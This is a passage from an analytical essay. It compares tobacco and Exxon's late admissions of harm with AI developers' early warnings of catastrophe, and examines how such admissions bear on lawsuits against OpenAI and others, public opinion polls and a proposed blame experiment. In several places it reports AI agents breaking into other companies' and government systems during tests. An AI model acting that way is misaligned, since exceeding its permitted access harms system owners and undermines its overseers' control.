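Both studies adjusted for cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control, but other programmes were running at the same time, and CrimeSolutions advises caution. The advertisements also mixed accusations against the industry with facts about death and addiction, and neither study can separate their effects. The body bags, rather than the industry's lies, may have put some teenagers off smoking.

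Some research comes closer to isolating the effect of accusing the industry. The review *Smoking Initiation Among Young Adults in the United States and Canada, 1998-2010* describes a comparison of young adults in states with and without aggressive anti-industry campaigns. In the campaign states, the odds of agreeing that "cigarette companies lie" were 1.6 times as high, and the odds of believing that the companies deny addiction were twice as high. People with these beliefs disliked the industry more, and those who disliked it had generally progressed less far towards regular smoking. *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages* cites similar findings for the "truth" campaign, where hostility to the industry accounted statistically for part of the link between seeing the advertisements and not smoking. Non-smokers may find it easier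 to dislike cigarette companies, so not smoking could partly explain the hostility.

The same problem affects a survey of 441 people working in tobacco control in Thailand. *Tobacco industry denormalization supports stronger tobacco control policies* (Glantz, 2024) reports that those who knew more about the industry's tactics had a lower opinion of it. But advocates knew the most about these tactics, and they had presumably chosen the work because they disapproved of the industry.

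Messages from the companies seem to have had less effect. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* compared the "truth" campaign with Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke". Exposure to "truth" strengthened anti-smoking beliefs among all kinds of young people, whereas the company's campaign did so only among those already at low risk of smoking. In 2006 a federal judge ordered cigarette makers to publish corrective statements about their past deception, but the statements did not start running until 2017. *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Agaku and colleagues, 2020) found that fewer than half of the adults surveyed had seen any of them. Smokers who had seen them were more likely to intend to quit but no more likely to have tried.

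Accusations also seem to need repeating to stay effective. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) drew on eight surveys of about 1,800 young Floridians each, six during the state's original campaign and two after it ended. Smoking was still falling in 2004, but by 2006 it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and over. The study had no comparison state, so something other than the end of the campaign may have caused the rise.

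The "truth" results show that a campaign could attack the industry effectively after its largest company had begun to confess. They can't show how much the confession weakened the campaign, because nobody ran the same campaign in a country where Philip Morris was still denying everything. Many of the teenagers who saw "truth" had also probably never heard of the Philip Morris website. California had used advertisements critical of the industry since 1990, well before any admission. The National Academies report that adult smoking there fell from 22.7% to 18% in four years, about twice the national rate of decline. But that programme also targeted second-hand smoke and helped adults to quit, so it is a poor comparison for a youth campaign ten years later.

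### Exxon learns to say "risk"

The date of Exxon's admission depends on how plain an admission has to be. Matthews and Eaton (2023), reporting for the *Wall Street Journal*, put it in 2006, the year after Raymond's television remarks about sunspots. When the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, accused the company of spreading "inaccurate and misleading" views, Exxon replied that the build-up of greenhouse gases "poses risks that may prove significant for society and ecosystems". That is a good date for the end of open denial. But in the quoted words Exxon didn't acknowledge that the planet is warming or that its products are the cause, so anyone who requires that much will date the admission later. As late as 2021, chief executive Darren Woods told Congress only that greenhouse gases "can contribute" to climate change, according to Documented's *Exxon is still denying climate science*.

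Supran and Oreskes found in 2021 that the letter was part of a general change in Exxon's language. They used software to analyse the company's internal papers, scientific publications and the advertisements it had placed in the *New York Times* since 1972. Scimex's *ExxonMobil mimicked the tobacco industry in its climate change communications* summarises their finding that by the mid-2000s the company had moved from open doubt to calling climate change a "risk", and that it shifted responsibility onto consumers, as the cigarette makers had.

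Calling global warming a risk in 2006 understated it, because thermometers had already recorded it. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so "risk" is the accurate word and critics can't fairly call it a euphemism. It would be a euphemism for a developer to write that its agents "might" break into other people's computers if they had already done so.

Matthews and Eaton also looked at what Exxon's leaders said in private after 2006, reading summaries of documents the company had given to New York's attorney general and speaking to former executives. In 2008, the year Exxon announced it would stop funding groups that questioned climate science, one of its managers supported helping the American Petroleum Institute, an industry lobby group, to write a paper on uncertainty. In 2011 Rex Tillerson, then chief executive, had the words "weather extremes and storms" removed from a draft disclosure.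 His chief of staff said Tillerson thought mentioning a link between climate change and weather gave the idea "more credibility than he would like". In 2012 Tillerson wanted Exxon's researchers to engage with the UN climate panel "to influence" it, and in 2015 he told the board that the target of limiting warming to 2 °C was "something magical".

Some of this is ordinary disagreement. A person can call the panel's worst-case scenario "not credible", as Tillerson did, without doubting that the planet is warming, and the summaries show him asking sensible questions about volcanoes and climate models. The deleted words are more damaging, because his chief of staff recorded a concern about how the public would see the connection. Woods replied that the documents look bad "when taken out of context". The journalists had the lawyers' summaries, so outsiders can't easily judge how much context is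 missing.

The accusation against Exxon clearly continued after the admission. Campaigners adopted #ExxonKnew in 2015, nine years after the letter to the Royal Society, and relied mainly on papers from the 1970s and 1980s. But they never had to rely on past denial alone. In 2021 activists secretly recorded an Exxon lobbyist saying the company had "aggressively" fought climate science. Documented then obtained a recording of a company vice president, Erik Oswald, telling an industry gathering that climate change was a risk but not a "catastrophic inevitable risk". Exxon dismissed the lobbyist's remarks and said it had "long acknowledged" that climate change was real and serious.

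Oswald's remark shows how the argument changes after an admission, because both sides now accepted the danger and were disputing its size. Documented called the remark denial, but Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist it interviewed, pointed out that science has no definition of "catastrophe" and that Oswald was expressing an opinion. Coxon's complaint about the mild public language of AI executives leads to the same kind of dispute.

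### Confessing before the harm

The cigarette and oil companies admitted the harm their products caused very late. The Surgeon General had linked smoking to disease in 1964, when 42% of Americans smoked. By 2000, nearly everyone who wanted to know about the link to lung cancer already did, so the public learned almost nothing new about cigarettes from Philip Morris's admission. The company's opponents already had victims, archives and decades of false statements as evidence against it, so they could welcome the admission and keep using that evidence.

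AI developers began to warn of catastrophe before one had happened and before most of the public had thought about the possibility. Their accusers can still demand action, as tobacco's critics did after the Philip Morris admission, and press for clearer wording. But they have no years of denial to quote in advertisements against the people now admitting the risk, and no death toll to represent with body bags piled outside a company's headquarters.

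But if a frontier developer later played down the danger, perhaps to reassure investors or defeat a law, critics could quote its leaders' earlier warnings against it. They can already ask Altman what he learned between his 2015 blog post and his calmer 2025 essay.

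## What an admission changes in court

Lawyers have quoted Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world in at least three lawsuits against OpenAI. The remark helps them prove recklessness much more than fraud. To prove recklessness, they have to show that the company was aware of the danger, and a warning from its chief executive is very good evidence of that. An honest warning doesn't help prove fraud, which requires something false that the company told people.

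Florida has made both kinds of claim. On 1 June 2026 it became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped people plan mass shootings, encouraged others to kill themselves and made teenagers dependent on it. Many of these allegations come from press reports.

### What each claim requires

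The complaint has ten counts. The table covers the six that show most clearly how an admission matters.

| Claim | What Florida has to show | Effect of having admitted the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | OpenAI made a false statement that mattered to consumers, and they relied on it | Weakens the claim, unless OpenAI also said the opposite |
| Consumer deception | A statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | Weakens the claim in the same way |
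| Failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a hazard it knew or should have known about | Weakens the claim only if the warning covered the hazard that hurt someone |
| Negligence | OpenAI took too little care and so caused a foreseeable harm | Strengthens the claim by showing that OpenAI foresaw the harm |
| Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded other people's lives or safety | Strengthens the claim, because nobody can consciously disregard an unknown danger |
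| Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than consumers expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | Helps a little, though the claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI knew |

Florida describes gross negligence as close to recklessness, and it is one of the counts on which the state reserves the right to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Florida did not use strict liability, the doctrine that is hardest on defendants, which makes anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting, pay for the harm it causes however careful they were. An executive's statement that his work might wreck civilization would help a lawyer argue that AI development is abnormally dangerous, but the doctrine would apply only after the work had caused harm.

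The consumer protection counts could be expensive. Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users in the state, the maximum penalty would be

1,000,000 × $10,000 = $10 billion

Florida's fraud claim concerns OpenAI's assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", not the risk of extinction. When it announced the suit, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused the company of "concealing serious risks" from the public, meaning risks to users and children. Florida can consistently say that OpenAI hid those risks while talking openly about a larger one, because hearing that AI might end the world doesn't help a parent judge whether a chatbot will give a child tips on starving herself.

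A judge who finds that a company deceived the public can order it to correct what it said, as a federal judge ordered the cigarette makers to do in 2006. Such an order would achieve little against an AI executive who has already publicly acknowledged the danger. Someone who objects to what he is building has to ask the court to order him to change how he builds it, which judges are usually more reluctant to do.

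### Why the climate suits need the deception

Exxon's accusers have taken the charge of concealment to court. Nearly 60 state and local governments have sued energy companies over climate damage since 2017, according to the National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor*. At least four of the suits allege racketeering, as mirandacgreen reports in *The Supreme Court Case That Could End Local Climate Suits*.

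In the suit that now matters most, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Exxon and Suncor in 2018 for the cost of dealing with droughts, wildfires and other extreme weather. According to Colorado Politics' *U.S. Supreme Court to hear bid by oil companies* (2026), Boulder alleges that both companies had known for decades that fossil fuels would change the climate, and misrepresented or concealed what they had found. Boulder's claims include public nuisance and trespass, either of which a plaintiff can usually prove without showing that anybody lied.

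Boulder stresses the deception because it makes the suit look local. The companies say Boulder is really trying to regulate emissions worldwide, which no state has the power to do. The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that Boulder has the stronger argument for using Colorado law if judges see an ordinary case about deceptive conduct and injuries in Colorado. If they see a case about global pollution, the Supreme Court's earlier decisions on pollution that crosses state lines matter much more.

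Courts have disagreed about whether climate suits like Boulder's are claims for damages or attempts to regulate. Colorado's highest court let Boulder's suit proceed in May 2025, reasoning that a claim for damages isn't regulation just because companies may change their conduct in response. One dissenting judge predicted "regulatory chaos" if every local government could sue. Maryland's highest court dismissed three similar suits in 2026. The National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* quotes a Maryland judge as writing that "no amount of creative pleading" could disguise an attempt to regulate global conduct.

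The US Supreme Court heard the Boulder case on 5 October 2026. Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said that under the court's precedents, interstate pollution is a federal matter, while Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the court's review "premature". Justice Samuel Alito did not take part, so the court could split four to four. That would leave the Colorado ruling in place, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The case was still undecided on 20 November, when Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026) published *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*. After eight years, Boulder's suit has not reached a trial about what Exxon knew. A similar suit by Honolulu has got further. The trial judge there refused to rule for the oil companies without a trial, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme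 Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*.

Some states have passed "climate superfund" laws that charge the largest oil producers for the effects of their emissions, regardless of what the companies knew or said. Two federal courts recently struck down New York's version, according to Andrée and colleagues. This suggests that an accuser who relies on harm alone will also face the objection that the problem is too big for one state, though it doesn't show that a deception claim would have survived.

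This objection will probably be worse for people who sue AI developers. If a developer has hidden nothing, a suit against it for creating a global danger is hard to describe as anything but an attempt to regulate AI. In 2025 a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT in his state until the company could demonstrate adequate safety measures. According to his account, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* (Today Headline), OpenAI replied that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president.

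AI developers lack one defence that the oil companies have. Exxon and Suncor can argue that the Clean Air Act, a federal law, bars Boulder's claims, but Congress has passed no comparable law on AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard". A standard that overrode state law could give AI developers a similar defence. An accuser therefore has reason to check how any federal bill that OpenAI supports would affect lawsuits, as well as what safety rules it contains.

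### Proving that a company knew

A plaintiff whose case depends on what the defendant knew can use the defendant's public statements from the day the suit begins. Florida's lawyers said they made their allegations about the defendants' public statements from "personal knowledge" and all the others on "information and belief", the phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but can't yet prove. They could read Altman's blog, while tobacco's opponents had to force millions of pages out of the companies to show what the companies knew.

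Florida's complaint has a part headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them", which begins with Altman's 2015 remark. Florida also quotes him on the guns, gold and gas masks he had collected, and on land in California he could fly to if "A.I. attacks us". Florida implies that he had prepared for his own safety but not for the state's.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Even the Hawaii plaintiff conceded that Altman was "probably joking" in 2015. But Altman's signature on the 2023 statement about extinction can't be dismissed as a joke, and neither can a passage in a share prospectus.

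A more serious weakness is that what a defendant knew has to match the harm that occurred. In its defective design claim, Florida argues that the defendants knew of ChatGPT's potential to cause harm including, "according to them", the extinction of humanity. But Altman's 2015 warning was about superhuman machine intelligence, and it doesn't show that he expected a chatbot to encourage a teenager to kill himself. Florida's lawyers seem to have seen this problem, because their next paragraph begins "More immediately" and turns to suicide and violence.

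Their evidence about OpenAI's testing fits those harms much better. Florida alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI learned of an upcoming Google release and moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to the day before. To do so, it allegedly cut safety evaluation from the months the model required to one week, and Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. Florida also says that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling advanced AI but provided only 1 to 2%. If Florida can prove the GPT-4o allegations, a jury could judge a specific decision by an identifiable person. Proof would also hurt OpenAI's race defence, since it would show that the company cut its testing short to beat a rival by one day.

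Florida says OpenAI has known since at least 2023 that its models may give "advice on committing crimes", citing a technical report that OpenAI published. OpenAI can answer that it hid nothing. But Exxon's scientists published too, and publishing did not excuse what the company told newspaper readers. Few parents read technical reports, and Florida can argue that the advertisements they saw gave the opposite impression.

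Florida still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, however much OpenAI knew. One of the state's main examples is a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded five. Investigators say that the accused man consulted ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and where on the campus to attack. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the chatbot had given factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged violence, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). Altman's statements about extinction don't help Florida rebut that defense. Victims' families and survivors have also sued, and in November 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss their amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

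More than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI in June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). Character.AI, another chatbot company, had settled. Courts had also refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In one case from April 2026, a woman says that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she is claiming negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and is seeking punitive damages. She can win without a jury deciding anything about superintelligence. For now, plaintiffs have better prospects in court with injuries like hers than with the danger that AI executives talk about most.

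### What a prospectus protects

Anthropic's prospectus also contains a carefully worded admission, but it protects the company only against people who buy its shares. They can sue if a prospectus misled them about something important. Because Anthropic described the danger, it can tell a shareholder who later loses money that he was warned. It also warned investors that people might sue over harm caused by its models, so the cost of losing such a suit shouldn't surprise them either.

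This only works if the description is accurate. Investors could still complain if a company wrote that its models might one day break into other people's systems when it knew that they already had. (Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins.)

Someone injured by a model is in a different position from an investor who was warned of the risk. Suppose a demolition firm warns its shareholders that a blast could damage the houses next door, and it does. The firm still has to pay the neighbours, who never agreed to the risk, and their lawyer would probably read the warning to the jury. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's computers, the hospital could use Anthropic's prospectus in the same way.

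The practical passages would help the hospital more than the sentence about existential risk. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate". It also said that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. If an inherited flaw later hurt someone, Anthropic could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS that the company was asking investors to pay for a race while acknowledging that safety might fall behind. A plaintiff's lawyer might make a similar argument.

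Anthropic's lawyers could not have avoided this problem by leaving the warning out. Omitting it would have weakened the company's defence against investors, and its leaders had already said more in interviews than appears in the prospectus.

### Stopping a catastrophe before it happens

No court can award damages for human extinction. American courts generally don't award damages for a risk that has not yet caused injury, and after extinction there would be no plaintiffs or defendants. A plaintiff worried about extinction therefore has to ask for an injunction, a court order requiring the defendant to do something or stop doing something.

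In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, a group of anonymous internet users sued OpenAI, mainly for training its models on their personal data. They also quoted Altman's 2015 remark and asked the court to freeze the company's products until an independent council could approve their uses. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that they compared AI to a plane that many experts thought had a 10% chance of killing everyone on board.

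On 28 September 2026, Florida asked a state judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. By then the state could rely on more than Altman's remarks. The Next Web's *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (2026) reports that the motion cites several incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face and attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites. A judge will want evidence that harm is likely, and an agent having already broken into another company's systems is better evidence of that than a forecast.

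Florida's lawyers also used the company's own calls for restraint against it. In the motion, they described the injunction as one the defendants have "publicly endorsed" and wrote that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, invited Altman to join the request if he meant what he said about slowing down.

This is clever, but Altman supported a slowdown across the industry, and Florida's injunction would bind only OpenAI. The company's spokesperson said it wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry—not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. This repeats the race defence, which would be more convincing if OpenAI had told the judge what order covering all developers it would accept.

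The motion may also overstate what OpenAI has admitted. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), from a conservative outlet that sympathises with Uthmeier, says the motion attributes to OpenAI the claim that ChatGPT "poses an existential risk to the continued survival of humankind". Altman's best-known warnings, however, are about much more capable systems. A judge who notices the difference may trust the rest of the motion less. Judge Heather Beato was considering the motion in early October.

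In November four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued in California to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI business, SpaceXSI, from developing or deploying new models. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that they also want the court to prohibit work on AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight. If they won, the order would restrain all five companies, so none could complain that it had handed the lead to one of the others, though all could still argue that it had handed the lead to China.

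The plaintiffs' case depends heavily on admissions. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* quotes them as writing, "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems," and reports that they cite both Altman's 2015 remark and Amodei's 25% estimate. But Altman's remark doesn't show what Google knew, and the evidence against Meta is likely to be thinner because its leaders have often dismissed the danger.

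The advocacy groups also have to show that the companies have injured them in particular. According to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, they say AI has forced them to divert resources from other work. The companies can reply that a group shouldn't be able to create its own injury by deciding to spend money on a problem. Florida doesn't have this difficulty, because its attorney general sues on behalf of the public.

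A judge asked to order a halt to AI development would readily accept that extinction is irreparable. The judge would find it much harder to decide how likely extinction is and whether the order would make it less likely. An admission helps on the question of likelihood, since a company that has warned the public about a danger can't easily dismiss it as science fiction in court. But even an executive who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe is saying that it probably won't happen. A Florida judge who halted development in California would also face the objection the oil companies have raised against Boulder, that one state is trying to govern conduct far outside its borders.

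A narrower order would be easier to justify. For example, a judge could require OpenAI to have outsiders check that its agents can't reach the internet during security tests, and forbid further tests until the outsiders have confirmed this. The company's records of past break-ins would be enough to support that order, and nobody would have to prove a catastrophic risk.

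## What surveys and experiments show about the audience

A campaign has to persuade people who will never read a complaint or a prospectus, though it doesn't have to meet a court's standard of proof. Pollsters questioned the public about AI companies many times in the weeks after Coxon resigned, and researchers have tested which dangers make people want to act. The results show a good deal about whether people trust the companies, but much less about whether admitting a danger changes how people assign blame.

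### Trust in the companies

Ipsos finished the most useful of these polls on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Coxon's resignation. It questioned 1,277 American adults online for Reuters, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and for more oversight. These two groups must overlap by at least

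73 + 69 − 100 = 42 percentage points

So at least 42% of respondents had followed the companies' calls for restraint and still worried that the companies were doing too little. Openness about the danger doesn't satisfy everyone. It may still have helped the companies, since the same people might have been angrier if they had kept quiet.

The poll also bears on the race defence. When Ipsos asked which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose keeping the United States ahead of the rest of the world. An executive who uses that defence could call this a false choice, but he would have to explain why to the public, because most people don't seem to think winning the race is a good enough reason by itself.

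It is less clear whether the warnings turned people against AI. The share of Americans who told Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of almost four points. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found opinion moving the other way. In its survey of 1 to 5 October, 46% viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. (The earlier survey may itself have followed Coxon's thread, so this isn't a clean comparison of before and after.)

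LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September Opinium poll in which almost one in four adults in Britain said the warnings had led them to stop using AI or use it less. Most of this group had only cut down, and people often misjudge why they changed a habit. In the same poll, 37% wanted a pause in developing the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards, and 18% wanted development to stop altogether.

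The British public distrusted self-regulation before the September warnings. In *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,911 adults taken earlier in 2026, only 10% were confident in voluntary industry guidelines and 85% wanted stronger laws. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that in late 2025, 89% of 1,928 adults agreed that AI products should stay off the market "until they are proved to be safe", even if this slowed things down. That is close to Häggström's view of who bears the burden of proof. But people can easily agree with a statement about safety that mentions only a vague drawback, and many of those who agreed were presumably using chatbots that nobody had proved safe.

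YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a single question put to Americans on 13 November, covers trustworthiness "in general", so it doesn't distinguish thinking that AI leaders lie from doubting their promises. Someone could believe every warning Amodei has given and still call him untrustworthy because he goes on building what he warns about. A campaigner would want separate questions on whether AI executives tell the truth about the danger and whether they can be relied on to act well. Exxon's accusers attacked both its honesty and its conduct, but an accuser of Anthropic mostly needs the public to agree that the company can't be relied on to act well.

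Questions about responsibility can be ambiguous too. Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said federal officials should play a major role in setting safety standards, but that concerns who should prevent a harm, not who would be to blame for it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) addresses blame more directly. Participants considered scenarios with lower and higher stakes and could hold the user, "the developer or deployer", or the AI system itself responsible. Someone who blames the system is choosing what Stone would call a mechanical cause. The "developer or deployer" option is too broad to be useful to a campaign against frontier developers, because it covers both OpenAI and a hospital that uses OpenAI's model badly.

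### Worry about extinction

Estimates of how many people fear extinction depend heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked Americans how high they thought the risk of human extinction was, and only 33% said it was high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two results are compatible, because people often worry about risks they consider unlikely.

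Extinction ranked last among the AI risks in the October poll. More respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), causing people to lose the ability to make their own decisions (62%), and increasing economic inequality (54%). Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to call the risk of extinction high (40% to 24%), so a campaign that relies on it may struggle to stay bipartisan.

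These figures matter to an accuser because an executive's admission is most damning to people who believe it. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may see the executive as a fantasist or a salesman, but can still want restraint for other reasons. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

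### Which dangers make people act

People can worry about a danger without being ready to act on it. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches protest movements, examined this difference in a preregistered randomised trial in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group's earlier funding proposal on Manifund, describes a plan to record both what people said they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition. In the trial, more than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

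On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score. Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the index probably measures each harm relative to the one that made readers most willing to act. If so, the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were prepared to act.

Environmental harm is easier to campaign on than extinction. A data centre stands in a particular place, neighbours can hear it and see their electricity bills, and a council can refuse it permission. Extinction has no location or date, and an ordinary person can't easily tell which official could prevent it. The low score fits Benford and Snow's account of resonance.

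*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a separate test with 1,063 people in which existential risk was also the weakest theme. The strongest themes were jobs and children, which differs from the result of the other test. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) says that AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in Social Change Lab's research, and infers that it is the danger most likely to provoke protest. There is reason to doubt that inference, because environmental harms ranked first on the trial's index of whether people would act.

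The trial compared different harms but didn't compare culprits, so it can't show whether people would respond better to the risk of extinction if they read that a particular executive expects a serious chance of it and is going ahead anyway. Naming a culprit might help somewhat, because people can demand that a company reverse its decision. But in the American experiment on health-care narratives, changing whom people blamed didn't make them keener to act.

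A campaign that talks about extinction probably won't distract people from present harms, although Kayser-Bril suspects that the industry's warnings do. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate problems. The experiments measured readers' concerns, and politicians negotiating a law may behave differently.

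### An evening at Harvard

People can become more worried that AI will cause human extinction when they hear the argument for it at length. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

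About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across the surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if AI companies proceeded "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change because people could only choose among seven ranges. The average rose by just 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

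Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the result is what one would expect if the experts had already heard the arguments.

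A split of 29 to 6 is very unlikely to be due to chance. Social pressure could still explain part of it, since people had just listened for an hour to a speaker who wanted them to worry, and no comparison group heard a different talk. The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the wording of the 2023 statement that Altman and Amodei signed. In a national poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with it, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

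Kestin and Soares didn't ask about blame, so their results wouldn't show whom the audience blamed even if it had been representative. Someone who leaves such a talk more frightened might blame the companies, governments or competition with China, or might conclude that only the companies understand the problem.

### Separating the lie from the harm

A general poll about Exxon can't isolate the effect of concealment on blame, because someone who blames Exxon may be reacting to the warming, the lobbying or the deception. A rise in blame after the 2015 articles wouldn't show that concealment was the cause either, since people were hearing more about climate change itself in the same years. The studies of the American "truth" advertisements had a similar problem.

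An experiment could measure how much deception adds to blame by telling one group about an oil company's emissions and a second group about the same emissions and the company's public denials, then comparing how much each group blames the company. This wouldn't measure the effect of admitting the risk, because the first group would have read about a company that said nothing, not one that had warned the public.

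### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared a company that hid a danger with one that admitted the same danger, when both then behaved identically. The stealing-thunder experiments came close, but they mostly varied who revealed a wrong that was already over, and hypocrisy studies varied what wrongdoers said about their own conduct. The missing comparison is the one that matters for AI, and it would be fairly simple to test.

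Researchers could invent a company whose scientists tell its board that a new product has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that kills millions. The board votes to go ahead for the sake of profit. Nobody has yet been hurt, and people can't protect themselves by refusing to buy the product. Every participant would read these facts in the same newspaper report, which quotes the board's minutes. Only the company's earlier public statement would differ between participants.

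| Version | What the company had told the public |
|---|---|
| Denial | The product carries no serious danger |
| Silence | Nothing about the danger |
| Admission | Its scientists put the chance of a disaster at 10% |

The version with silence is there because a company can hide a danger without lying about it. If people blamed the denying company much more than the silent one, the lie would matter more than the missing information. An invented company is better than a real one because many participants already have opinions about Exxon or OpenAI. (The researchers would have to tell everyone afterwards that the story was made up.)

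Researchers should mainly ask participants whether the company was wrong to go ahead, and ask separately whether it was wrong in what it told the public. Otherwise, participants might express their anger about the lie by condemning the decision. Researchers should also ask how likely participants think a disaster is. All of them would have read the same 10% figure, but those who read about a denial might suspect that the true risk was higher and blame the company more for that reason. Participants should also get the chance to sign a real petition for stricter safety laws, because Social Change Lab's results suggest that concern is a poor predictor of action.

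The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that about half of participants condemn the decision, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between two versions. By the usual conventions, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. These choices give the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of people in each group:

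n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Three versions would therefore need about 4,710 people. The researchers should specify in advance that the main comparison is denial against admission, so that they can't pick whichever pair happens to differ. If they found no difference at all in a sample of this size, a true gap of more than about 3.5 points would be unlikely.

Smaller groups would miss effects that a campaign might care about. Social Change Lab's proposal planned eight groups. If the trial of 3,467 people used eight equal groups, each had about 430 members, enough to detect differences of about 9.5 points on a yes-or-no question but not much smaller ones. The proposal's budget was $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people. It is unclear whether that covered one country or two, so recruiting 4,710 participants at those rates would cost between about $19,000 and $39,000.

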